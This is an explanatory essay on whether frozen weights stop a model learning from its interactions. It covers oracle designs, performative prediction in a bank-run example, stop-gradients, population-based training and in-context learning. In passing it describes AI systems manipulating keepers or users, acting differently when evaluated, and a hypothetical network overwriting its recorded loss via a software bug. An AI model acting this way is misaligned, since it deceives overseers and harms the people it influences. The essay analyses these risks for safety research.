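# Whether frozen weights stop a model from learning about its own interactions

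## Fixed weights, changing context and what an oracle is for

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its response to a given input depends on a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's output fits the training data. The developer usually stops adjusting them after that, so the model that the public uses has frozen weights, which stay the same no matter how many people use it or what they type. A new version is a new set of weights that the developer trained before releasing it.

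Some proposals for safe AI limit what a system can learn from its interactions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a question-answering system that keeps no memory between queries and whose training has no feedback loop with the outside world. A model that merely has frozen weights can still respond to an exchange, as when a user corrects a chatbot and its next answer improves. Some people may still hope that such a model, because its weights cannot change, cannot find out who its users are or how its answers affect them, and so cannot get better at influencing them. How far that hope is justified depends on exactly what stays fixed and on what "learning" means.

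### Weights and context

We can write the model as a function f(θ, c) of its weights θ and its context c. The context is everything the model receives at one moment, including the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has attached. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. It produces a list of probabilities for the next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. Ordinary software picks a token from that list, appends it to c and runs the network again. An answer of 300 tokens takes roughly 300 forward passes, all with the same θ, and c grows by one token each time.

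Training is what moves θ. In its simplest form, a training step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L measures how badly the network did on some examples, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which L rises fastest, and η is a small step size. To freeze the weights is to stop taking such steps. That puts no condition at all on c, which in a conversation grows like this:

c₁ = (s, u₁)

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, uₜ₊₁)

s stands for the standing instructions, uₜ for the person's message at turn t, and aₜ for the model's reply, which comes from running f on cₜ. θ has no subscript because it is the same throughout. By the tenth turn, the context holds nine of the model's answers and the person's responses to them. Each reply aₜ influences the person's next message, uₜ₊₁, which becomes part of the model's next input. This cycle is the interaction loop. A program can take the person's place in it by running code the model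 writes and returning the error messages.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses an even shorter formula, f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a is the answer. It leaves out the weights because they do not vary, and it calls language models memory-less functions. Nothing carries over from one call to the next, so anything relevant from an earlier call has to go into the new prompt. A system like this, whose output depends only on the current input, is usually called "stateless".

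Having frozen weights is easy to confuse with being stateless, but the two are independent. A system with frozen weights can still keep records if a program saves notes to a file and pastes them into c the next day. It is also possible for a developer to retrain a system's weights every night while the system keeps no records.

### One turn of a chat

*Using the Messages API*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, shows how c grows. In its example, a program sends Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 a two-word greeting, which comes to 12 input tokens with formatting, and the reply takes 6. The program then asks for a description of language models. This second request has 30 input tokens because it contains the greeting, the reply and the new question. The model receives its earlier reply as text in the new input. Developers can also write the earlier "assistant" messages by hand, so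 the model may not have produced them. OpenAI's API works the same way by default. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless" and tells developers to append the previous output to the next input.

The code that does this resending is part of the scaffold, the ordinary program code that sends inputs to a model and controls what happens to its outputs. Van Duijn and colleagues call the scaffold a harness. In a consumer chatbot, the company runs the scaffold and the user never sees it.

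The weights persist after a reply and serve every other customer at the same time. The transcript lasts as long as somebody stores it and sends it back. The developer's program usually does this, but the provider can too. Anthropic has a trial feature that holds the conversation on its own servers and deletes it within an hour of its last use. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, but puts no such limit on its stored conversations, which a program can resume in another session or on another device. OpenAI does not train on data from this service without the customer's explicit consent, so a stored conversation ordinarily reaches the model only through c.

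Cached activations don't last as long. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. The second request in the example begins with the same tokens as the first, so the provider can reuse the activations for that shared beginning instead of recomputing them. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, such a cache lasts five minutes by default, renewed at each use, or an hour at extra cost. It adds no information to the weights and the transcript, because if the provider deletes it, the network computes the same numbers again from the same text.

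The other activations are lost, and so are the probabilities of the tokens that the software did not pick. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and whether that reasoning is kept depends on the product. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the scaffold removes it from later inputs on older Claude models but keeps it by default on most newer ones. OpenAI returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and some models have a setting that can carry reasoning from earlier turns into the next one. So a developer can change how much carries over between turns without changing θ.

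The context window limits the length of c, to as many as a million tokens on some Claude models. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills, an effect known as context rot. Near the limit, the scaffold can drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. An episode is a stretch of interaction that ends when the scaffold wipes the context completely.

The length of an episode matters a lot to designers of cautious question-answering systems. In a 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, each query goes to a "fresh instance", so identical queries get the same result. They add that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into the next query could turn it into an agent, which they want to avoid. An ordinary chat feeds earlier outputs and new input back to the model in this way on every turn.

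### Four meanings of learning about the loop

An oracle is an AI system restricted to answering questions. Suppose someone asks one every day whether a certain bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. Depositors read the forecast, and the next day's question includes how they responded.

"Learning about the loop" could mean at least four things. In the weakest sense, the oracle's forecasts adapt to the exchange. If the questioner complains for a week that the oracle raises too many false alarms, and its probabilities then drift downwards, its behaviour has changed in response to c. An outsider can check for this by giving the same model two transcripts that differ only in the complaints and comparing the answers.

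The network may also infer facts about the other party or the setting from the wording, such as that the user is an anxious depositor rather than a regulator, or that the whole exchange is a test. Comparing answers may miss such an inference, because it can be present in the activations without affecting today's forecast. Bengio and colleagues recommend that queries leave out any reference to the AI itself, since a hidden agent might work out its situation from the text of the question.

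It is a further step for the system to represent its own outputs as causes. Its picture of the bank then includes the forecast: announce that a run is likely, and more depositors will queue. That takes a self-model, a representation, inside the model, of itself as something whose outputs have effects. This may sound like the dangerous part, but Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, regard it as compatible with honesty. Their proposed system, the Scientist AI Predictor, estimates how probable it is that a given statement about the world is true, and some of those statements can concern the effects of its own published answers. What the design must rule out is an answer that the system gives because of those effects. (A weather service knows that its storm warnings empty the beaches, and nobody supposes that it forecasts storms for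 that purpose.)

Lastly, the training that set θ may have selected the system for the effects of its outputs. If a developer tries out many versions of the oracle and keeps those after whose forecasts the bank stayed calm, the surviving versions will tend to give calming forecasts. They can do so even if nothing inside them represents the link between a forecast and a queue of depositors. Bengio and colleagues see this kind of pressure in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the sort of answer that gets high ratings. The rater's approval is itself an effect of the answer. Their alternative is consequence-invariant training, which never favours a model because of the effects of its deployed answers.

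Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model can accurately describe the effects of its forecasts even if training never rewarded those effects, and a model that adjusts to complaints may have no representation of itself.

### What people want from an oracle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "Oracle AI", according to Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI*. Later work repeatedly cites *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012). They argue that human-level intelligence is probably not the upper limit for machines, and that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future according to its goals. Those goals might be flawed, and a general solution to that problem had proved considerably harder than people expected. An oracle is a way to get some of the benefit in the meantime, in which the machine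 supplies answers and only people act. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues have in mind using oracles to make forecasts, generate scientific hypotheses, and check the actions that other AI systems propose before they are allowed to proceed.

An oracle's weak point is its answers, because it can affect the world through the people who read them and act on them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes for the sake of argument that the system sits in a perfect box with a single output channel. Even then, a very capable system with a goal of its own might use that channel to trick, bribe or blackmail its keepers into giving it more control. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had already concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges, including the psychological vulnerabilities of the people asking the questions. A goal that looks harmless can also cause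 problems. Bengio and colleagues point out that an oracle that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions could do well by making the world more predictable.

Researchers have since tried to restrict oracles by boxing them, by changing their reward and, most recently, by changing how they are trained. This work has four aims, each of which gives a reason to care whether the weights are frozen.

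- The oracle does not choose its answers for their effects. The forecast about the bank should depend on the evidence about the bank, and on no preference about what depositors do next. In the words of Bengio and colleagues, the system should be "disinterested".
- It does not build up knowledge of its users. Someone who knows which arguments move a particular reader is better placed to manipulate that reader, and a system whose weights never change seems to have nowhere to keep such a file. Armstrong and O'Rourke have a related worry about long horizons. An oracle whose reward depends on many questions together might give a series of answers that are harmless one by one and dangerous in combination, so they want one of their designs to count only the reward from its next output.
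- It behaves in use as it did in testing. With frozen weights, the θ that passed the tests is the θ in service, which is presumably why freezing is reassuring in the first place. The inputs may differ, though, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour accordingly.
- It does not steer events by self-fulfilling forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the case of an oracle that names a stock as likely to rise, whereupon investors bid up the price. This can go wrong without any scheming. Bengio and colleagues describe a purely predictive system facing a question to which several different forecasts would each come true once announced. It has to give one of them, and accuracy alone does not settle which.

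## Freezing stops training on the effects of past answers

A self-fulfilling forecast can change the forecaster as well as the world, but only if a record of what happened gets back into the weights. For the bank oracle, this takes four steps:

1. The oracle announces a probability that the bank will suffer a run.
2. Depositors read the forecast, and some of them withdraw their money because of it.
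3. Somebody records whether a run took place.
4. The developer adjusts the weights to fit that record, so the next forecast comes from a slightly different network.

Freezing removes only step 4. A frozen model's forecast can still frighten depositors, and newspapers can still report the run. But repeating step 4 over several rounds can turn a model that makes mildly pessimistic forecasts into one whose forecasts cause runs, even though the developer never wanted that.

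### Forecasts that change their own outcome

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) traces the problem back almost a century to work on economic forecasting, including Oskar Morgenstern's in 1928. Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues gave it a general mathematical form in 2020 and called it performative prediction, meaning prediction in which announcing the forecast changes the outcome. The change can support the forecast or undermine it. Users click on what a recommender system ranks highly, which makes the ranking look right, while drivers who follow a traffic forecast can jam the road it recommended.

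In ordinary machine learning, the training examples z come from some fixed distribution D, and the developer looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss ℓ. In performative prediction the distribution depends on which model is in use, so D becomes D(θ). There are then two different things a developer might mean by the best model:

θ_PO = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

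θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_PS)

The performatively optimal model, θ_PO, has the lowest loss when each candidate is scored on the data that its own deployment would produce. The performatively stable model, θ_PS, is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data doesn't change it. If a model outputs only a single probability, it is stable when that probability is a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct after its announcement has affected the outcome.

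### The bank in numbers

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a bank run as their example, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. A simpler curve makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose the oracle publishes the same probability q for each of a thousand similar banks, and the real probability of a run is r(q):

r(q) = 0.05 if q is at most 0.2

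r(q) = 0.05 + 1.88(q − 0.2) if q is between 0.2 and 0.7

r(q) = 0.99 if q is at least 0.7

Depositors ignore a low forecast, panic at a high one, and react in proportion to one in between. A fixed point is a q for which r(q) = q, and there are three, at 0.05, about 0.37 and 0.99. An oracle is right if it announces 0.05, because about 50 of the thousand banks then suffer a run, but it is also right if it announces 0.99, because about 990 then do.

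Now let the developer retrain. The forecast that best fits a record of outcomes is the frequency of runs in it, so each round of retraining replaces q with r(q). An oracle that starts at 0.40 goes through

0.40 → 0.426 → 0.475 → 0.567 → 0.740 → 0.99

and one that starts at 0.35 goes through

0.35 → 0.332 → 0.298 → 0.235 → 0.115 → 0.05.

The two starting points differ by five percentage points, but one leads to a banking collapse and the other to a quiet year. The forecast of 0.37 is also a fixed point, but it is unstable because the curve has a slope of 1.88 there, so each round nearly doubles any deviation. The curve is flat at both ends, so retraining that reaches either end stays there. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) summarises Perdomo and colleagues' general proof that, under certain assumptions about the loss and the data, retraining converges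 to a unique stable model if the model's influence is weak enough, and that it can diverge if any one of those assumptions fails.

Every step in these two sequences is an honest correction, in which the developer sees that runs were a little more common than the oracle had announced and raises the forecast to match. The starting point, rather than anyone's preference, determines which outcome the banks get. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate forecasts of this kind are always achievable, however the predictions influence the data, and shows that they are often undesirable, as the forecast of 0.99 is.

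A developer could instead try out several oracles and keep the one with the smallest error. If y is 1 when a run happens and 0 when it doesn't, the expected squared error of a forecast is

E[(q − y)²] = (q − r(q))² + r(q)(1 − r(q)).

At a fixed point the first term is zero, so the remaining error comes from chance, and it is small when the outcome is nearly certain. It is 0.0475 at a probability of 0.05, about 0.233 at 0.37, and 0.0099 at 0.99. The oracle that causes the runs (at 0.99) has roughly a fifth of the error of the oracle that leaves the banks alone (at 0.05), so it wins a contest on realised error wherever the contestants started.

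With frozen weights, and with no outcomes in the context, q does not change. An oracle frozen at 0.40 will still announce 0.40 next year. That forecast is slightly wrong, and it is still a bad one to publish, since about 426 banks suffer a run, compared with 50 if the oracle had announced 0.05. Freezing only prevents the number of runs from climbing from 426 to 990. If a developer freezes the oracle after five rounds of retraining, it will keep announcing 0.99.

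Hardt instead controls the loop by retraining with a penalty on large predictions. In Hardt's setup, the average outcome is a part that does not depend on the model plus β times the model's prediction. With a penalty of strength δ, retraining converges whenever |β| is less than 1 + δ. On the bank's curve, δ = 1 halves every refitted forecast. Even an oracle that starts at 0.99 then drops to 0.495, 0.302 and 0.121, and settles at 0.025. The banks are safe, but the forecast is half the true rate of 0.05. Oesterheld and colleagues reject such penalties for honest forecasting because a penalized forecaster does best by misreporting, even when its forecasts have no influence.

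### Does gradient descent reward influence?

Retraining and selection treat the bank differently, although both use the same squared error. Researchers who study oracles have debated whether ordinary neural-network training is more like retraining or selection, and the answer depends on one term in a derivative.

Treat q as the oracle's only weight. After an outcome y, the training program computes the gradient of (q − y)², which is 2(q − y), and moves q a little in the opposite direction. Averaged over outcomes, that gradient is

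2(q − r(q)).

If we instead differentiate the expected error itself, remembering that r depends on q, we get

2(q − r(q)) + r′(q)(1 − 2q).

The extra term, the credit for influence, measures how much the error changes because the forecast has changed what depositors do. Ordinary training leaves it out because the program reads y from a file, treats it as a constant, and has no formula for depositors' behavior to differentiate. Programmers call a deliberate cut of this kind a stop-gradient.

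The two expressions can have opposite signs. At q = 0.40, the average training gradient is about −0.05, so training raises the forecast, towards the runs. The full derivative is about +0.32, so a method that followed it would gradually lower the forecast to 0.05. Starting from 0.50, the same method would raise it to 0.99. Credit for influence is therefore not always bad for the bank when a method only makes small changes to its forecast. It becomes bad when a method can compare distant forecasts and jump to the best-scoring one.

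Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* shows, for oracles in general, that training on the gradient of the realised score gives, on average, the update without the extra term, and that under suitable conditions this update leads to fixed points. Which fixed point it reaches depends on the starting weights and other incidental factors. Policy gradients, a family of reinforcement learning methods that try out answers and strengthen the ones that scored well, do include the influence, because they estimate the full derivative. A search over training settings also includes it if each setting is judged by the total loss over an episode, since the search will prefer settings whose forecasts made later outcomes easier to predict.

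A real network has billions of weights and answers many different questions, so an answer to one question could also affect a later one. *Partial Agency* considers an answer that slightly increases the error on one question but makes a later question much easier. When the later question comes up, the gradient strengthens whichever parts of the network exploit the easy question. It gives no special credit to the parts that made the question easy, which were already penalized for the added error on the earlier one. Other parts can benefit without that penalty, so the manipulative pattern tends to die out. According to the essay, the pattern could survive if the same parts happened to do both jobs, but that situation is fragile.

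In the comments, Wei Dai accepts this for later questions but objects that the current one is still open to manipulation. Training might produce a network that internally searches for a low recorded loss. If capable enough, such a network could output a string that exploits a bug in the training software and overwrites the loss. Another commenter finds this very unlikely, because a goal about one memory location requires a complicated model of the computer, and training tends to find simpler goals first. The exchange did not settle the matter. The objection concerns goals a network might develop internally, while the derivative above shows only what the training update credits.

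*Predictors as Agents* originally argued that a powerful enough predictor, trained on its own future inputs, would output whichever fixed point it could predict best. Its author later withdrew the argument, using the example of a model that generates fixed point A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. The world then produces A and B at those same rates, which is the distribution the model is trained to match. Even if B is much easier to predict in detail, training only improves the model's predictions of the details of each outcome and doesn't shift probability towards B.

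The people who deny that ordinary gradient descent rewards influence seem to be right. But this shouldn't reassure a developer much, because a forecaster can drift into causing runs without any reward for it, as the climb from 0.40 showed. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* describes a similar case, in which investors secretly watch a model's internal expectations about share prices. They buy when the model expects a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it expects a fall. The model is often wrong about falls and seldom wrong about rises, so it gradually stops expecting any price to fall.

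The same essay recommends postdiction, which means training on outcomes that were already settled when the model made its guess. GPT-3, for instance, was trained on text that already existed, so its guess about the next word could not change that word. If a developer trains a language model only on old text and then freezes it, the model never goes through step 4 for its own forecasts. Frozen weights alone don't guarantee this, because the data used before the freeze could include the effects of the model's earlier forecasts.

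### What happens when training includes a contest

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training methods lead a learner to act on an incentive to influence its own data. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. An incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner that, with unlimited capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden from a learner that would not.

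Their simplest test has no inputs. At each step, a predictor guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the guess for one of them is above 0.5, the other has no variance at the next step and is very easy to predict. A guess just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now in return for a lower error later. A predictor fails the test if it makes that trade.

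The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's immediate reward by half a point and lowers its reward at the next step by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximize only its immediate reward, so an agent that behaves as intended should defect every time. An agent that cooperates has started giving up immediate reward to improve its own future situation.

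Learners with ordinary gradient-based training almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. Every few steps, it replaces the weights and settings of the worst-performing fifth with copies from the best fifth, then makes small random changes to every learner's settings. The performance measure was unchanged, and each learner's objective still covered only the current step. Many populations now failed, especially large ones with frequent copying.

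The outer loop brought out the behaviour because it copies whole learners according to how well they have just done, whatever the reason. A learner that has just cooperated is in a better position, so it scores well and the loop copies the weights that made it cooperate. The gradient strengthens only the move that directly earned a good reward, while copying also strengthens the earlier move that made the reward possible.

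The copying can preserve cooperators even when it compares agents on only one step at a time. Krueger and colleagues describe five agents that all cooperate and each earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the loop copies it over one of the others. At the next step, the new defector earns 1/2 because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2 because it had just defected. The original now has the lowest score of the five, so the loop overwrites it with the newer copy. The defectors keep replacing each other, and the three cooperators survive.

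Two control experiments separated the possible causes. With a different outer loop, which adjusted the weights to raise the total reward over several steps, cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. The other control had no outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent still cooperated most of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent always learned to defect unless the researchers started it in a favourable state with one artificial bad memory of defecting.

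They also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, with and without population-based training. Population-based training made them accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and shifted the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the incentive. The simulation was designed to produce some shift, so the experiment measures how much population-based training adds to it.

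Rotating the learners among several copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own investments, brought behavior in the two small tests back close to normal but did not help with the recommender. Krueger and colleagues note that developers commonly hide these incentives by training offline, on data collected in advance, but they call this brittle if the developers don't know what could reveal the incentives again. Freezing a deployed model offers similar protection.

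### Choosing among frozen models

AI developers do something similar to the copying step in these experiments when they choose which of a model's checkpoints, the versions saved during training, to release. Suppose a developer tests two frozen checkpoints of the bank oracle, one that announces 0.05 and one that announces 0.99, and releases the second because it has the smaller squared error. No weight in either checkpoint has changed since the trial began, but the developer has released the oracle that causes runs, and chose it because the runs it caused made its error smaller.

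Choosing checkpoints by their deployment results is therefore also training on effects, through selection rather than the weight adjustments of step 4. In this example selection is worse, because retraining would at least have left the first oracle at 0.05. A company also trains on effects when it shows two versions of a chatbot to different groups of users and keeps the one with the better ratings.

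Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a predictor could come to exploit its influence even though nobody ran a gradient through the effects of its predictions:

- The model itself searches among possible predictions and picks the one with the highest expected score, because its designers built it that way or because it learned to.
- Some pressure other than gradient descent selects among models. Hudson's examples are population-based training and economic competition.
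- The model learned only from historical data but generalises badly, or at least unexpectedly, once it is in a setting where it can influence the outcome.
- Developers find a way to build powerful models that doesn't rely on gradients.

Freezing affects some of these far more than others. It doesn't prevent a search that the network already carries out within a single answer, or change how the network generalises to a new setting, because both depend on weights that training has already set. Competition can also continue among frozen models. If customers move to whichever forecasting service has the best record, the service that announces 0.99 will take business from the one that announces 0.05 without either company updating its model.

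The competition can also reward bad advice. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can match the actual death rate, because a forecast of 70% or less leads to a 90% death rate and a higher one leads to a 20% death rate. Gradient descent would keep moving the forecast back and forth across the threshold. The forecast with the best score is exactly 70%, the highest number at which patients don't get the extra care. Its expected squared error is 0.13, while a forecast just above 70%, which would save most of these patients, has an error of about 0.41. A hospital group that tried several frozen predictors and kept the most accurate one could end up with the 70% forecast.

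The best-scoring forecast in this case is also inaccurate, which is normal. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the prediction that maximises the expected score is almost never a fixed point. They simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes, and the average distance between the best-scoring prediction and the actual probabilities was 0.10. The bank example is an exception because its curve is flat near 0.99, so a small change in the forecast has no further effect on depositors.

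A toy experiment in Hudson (2024), an earlier version of Hudson's paper, shows what happens when training fully rewards a model for its influence. A model predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated user chose an action after reading the predictions. Hudson ran the gradient through the user's choice. The model became very accurate about whichever action the user took, because it steered the user towards actions with predictable results. It became less accurate about the actions overall, and the user's benefit stopped growing early on. Further training without that gradient removed some of the steering. A real developer has no differentiable model of the public and so could not compute the same gradient, but selecting the best of enough checkpoints can produce the same behaviour.

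Language models already go through versions of this loop. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes it in self-evolving language-model systems, where the deployed model shapes the data used to retrain it. The loop is slower when a company trains a successor on its chat logs. To get the full benefit of freezing, a developer also has to choose between versions using outcomes that no version's answers could have influenced, such as events that ended before any version made a forecast. Counterfactual oracles and joint scoring rules are meant to remove the incentive itself, which would make this choice matter less.

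## How a network with fixed weights can carry out learning

The frozen bank oracle kept forecasting 0.40 because its context contained no outcomes. If the developer pastes last year's results into each new question, the forecast can change although θ does not, and it can change in the same way that retraining would have changed it. A rule for adjusting a forecast to past results is a computation, and a network can carry it out with fixed weights. Researchers proved a version of this decades before large language models existed.

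### A learning rule inside the weights

A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back into itself at the next step, so it can carry information forward. Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate the algorithms that learn by changing weights. The theorem covers most of the networks and learning algorithms in use at the time. To demonstrate it, they took a network that learns by backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error, and turned it into a fixed-weight system. They concluded that a system can behave as a learner without changing any of its weights.

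The trick is to keep what the system learns in an activation instead of a weight. Take a model with a single weight w, which predicts wx. After each example (x, y), a training program would replace w with w − η(wx − y)x, where wx − y is the error and η is the step size. A fixed-weight network can hold the same quantity as an activation s and compute

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ − η(sₜxₜ − yₜ)xₜ

at each step. Its weights encode η and the arithmetic on the right-hand side. An observer who saw only the predictions could not tell this network from a model whose weight a program was editing. The difference appears when somebody clears the activations. The network then loses what it learned, but it still has the rule for learning it again.

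Younger, Conwell and Cotter followed this up in 1999 with networks that had backpropagation built into their fixed weights. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) describes something similar for the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Its transformer runs repeatedly on its own output to train a simulated model by gradient descent. The simulated model can be linear or a two-layer neural network.

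In these cases people worked out the weights by hand, but training can also produce them. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, recall that Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network in 2001 to do regression on examples in its input. After training on many tasks, the network could learn a new one without further weight changes. Researchers now call this in-context learning, meaning improvement at a task from information in the context, with no change of weights. It is best known from large language models, but Irie and Gershman point out that other architectures can do it too, and on data other than language.

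A network of this kind needs feedback on its errors. In one arrangement that Irie and Gershman describe, the network receives the correct answer to each question one step later, as an extra input. Ordinary text provides feedback in the same way, because a language model in training predicts the next word and then receives the actual next word as input. Training on internet text is therefore also practice at learning from feedback, which is why Irie and Gershman don't find in-context learning in language models surprising.

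### Attention as a step of gradient descent

A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, followed by a feedforward layer, which processes each token separately. The attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three fixed matrices to get a key k, a value v and a query q. To produce its output for one token, it compares that token's query with the key of every token in the context, and the products k · q serve as scores. Standard attention passes the scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive shares that add up to one, and returns the average of the values weighted by those shares. Linear attention leaves out the softmax:

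output = Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ · q)

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single layer of this kind can reproduce a step of gradient descent. Suppose the context contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and we want to fit a line y = wx to them. The squared error and its gradient are

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

∇L(w) = Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

One step from w = 0 gives the new weight w₁ = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. For a new input x, the updated model predicts

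w₁x = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢx

Linear attention returns exactly this if the key of each pair is xᵢ, its value is ηyᵢ, and the query is x.

Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and a step size of 0.2. Attention returns

0.2 × (2·1·3 + 4·2·3) = 0.2 × 30 = 6.

Gradient descent moves the weight from 0 to 0.2 × (2·1 + 4·2) = 2, and 2 × 3 is also 6. If the user replaces the pairs with (1, 5) and (2, 10), the same layer with the same weights returns 15, because the examples now follow y = 5x. The layer's own weights only select the x part of each pair as the key and the y part as the value, and set the step size. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the N examples, so in their notation the step here is η/N, with η = 0.4 and N = 2.)

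The step size of 0.2 happens to be exactly right for these inputs because it equals 1/(1² + 2²). With the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), the layer would compute a weight of 4 and predict twice the correct answer. A fixed learning rule can work on some data and fail on other data, as a badly chosen step size can in ordinary training.

If the starting weight W₀ is not zero, the construction stores W₀ in the matrix that produces the values, so each value is proportional to the starting model's error on that example. The layer can also update every token at once, replacing each yᵢ with the error that remains after the step. A second layer can then take another step on those errors, so K stacked layers can take K steps.

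To test whether training finds such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention layers on randomly generated regression tasks, usually with ten examples each, and used new tasks at every training step. On 10,000 further tasks, a single trained layer had the same error as one step of gradient descent with the best step size. Two methods can make the same predictions by different computations, so the researchers also examined the weights. After correcting for a difference in scale, they averaged the trained weights with their hand-constructed ones and found that the resulting layer performed just as well. On larger inputs than those used in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse to the same extent.

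The match with gradient descent was looser in networks closer to a real transformer. Trained networks with several linear attention layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs described them well. A single softmax layer with one head (one set of key, query and value matrices) could not match gradient descent, but a second head helped by cancelling most of the error that the softmax introduced. Real text also doesn't put a question and its answer in the same token. When the researchers put them in separate tokens, a two-layer network first copied each answer next to its question and then took one gradient step. The researchers expect their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in large models.

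"Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent" calls its trained networks mesa-optimizers, meaning models that are produced by optimization and also carry out optimization internally. The internal optimization in these networks only adjusts a line to reduce the squared error on pairs already in the context. This differs from Wei Dai's worry, which is about a network that searches internally for a low recorded loss.

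An even simpler mechanism can reproduce the bank oracle's retraining. A standard softmax attention layer receives one token for each of last year's thousand banks, with the value 1 if the bank suffered a run and 0 if it didn't. If all the keys are the same, each token gets 1/1000 of the attention, and the output is the frequency of runs. Suppose the oracle announces 0.40 and 426 banks then suffer runs. With those outcomes in its context, it will next announce 0.426. If its context always holds the latest results, its announcements climb to 0.99, as the retrained oracle's did, but θ never changes. Freezing the weights prevents this only if the outcomes also stay out of the context. Otherwise, freezing guarantees only that the change can be reversed, because clearing the context returns the oracle to its original 0.40.

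### Reading the context as a change of weights

The construction by von Oswald and colleagues relies on simplified attention and a regression task. A theorem by Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, applies to any context and to standard attention as well. Consider one transformer block, and let W be the first weight matrix of its feedforward layer. Let x be the token from which the model is about to make its prediction, and C the context before it. In its simplest form, the theorem is

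T_W(C, x) = T_{W+ΔW}(x), with ΔW = (W δA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The symbols mean the following:

- T_W(C, x) is the block's output for x with the context, and T_{W+ΔW}(x) is its output for x alone after W has become W + ΔW.
- A(C, x) is the vector that the attention layer passes on for x when the context is there, and A(x) is the vector it would pass on without it.
- δA = A(C, x) − A(x) is the difference that the context makes to that vector.
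- A(x)ᵀ is A(x) written as a row, and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of its squared entries, which must not be zero.

W δA is a column of numbers, and a column times a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another. This is called a rank-one matrix, and it is the simplest kind of change to a weight matrix. Multiplying ΔW by A(x) cancels the sum of squares and leaves W δA, which proves that (W + ΔW)A(x) = WA(x) + W δA = WA(C, x).

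Using single numbers in place of matrices shows how a larger input can have the same effect as a larger weight. If W is 5 and the attention layer outputs 2 without the context and 3 with it, the result with the context is 5 × 3 = 15. The formula gives ΔW = 5 × 1 × 2/4 = 2.5, which raises the weight to 7.5. Without the context, the result is then 7.5 × 2, which is also 15.

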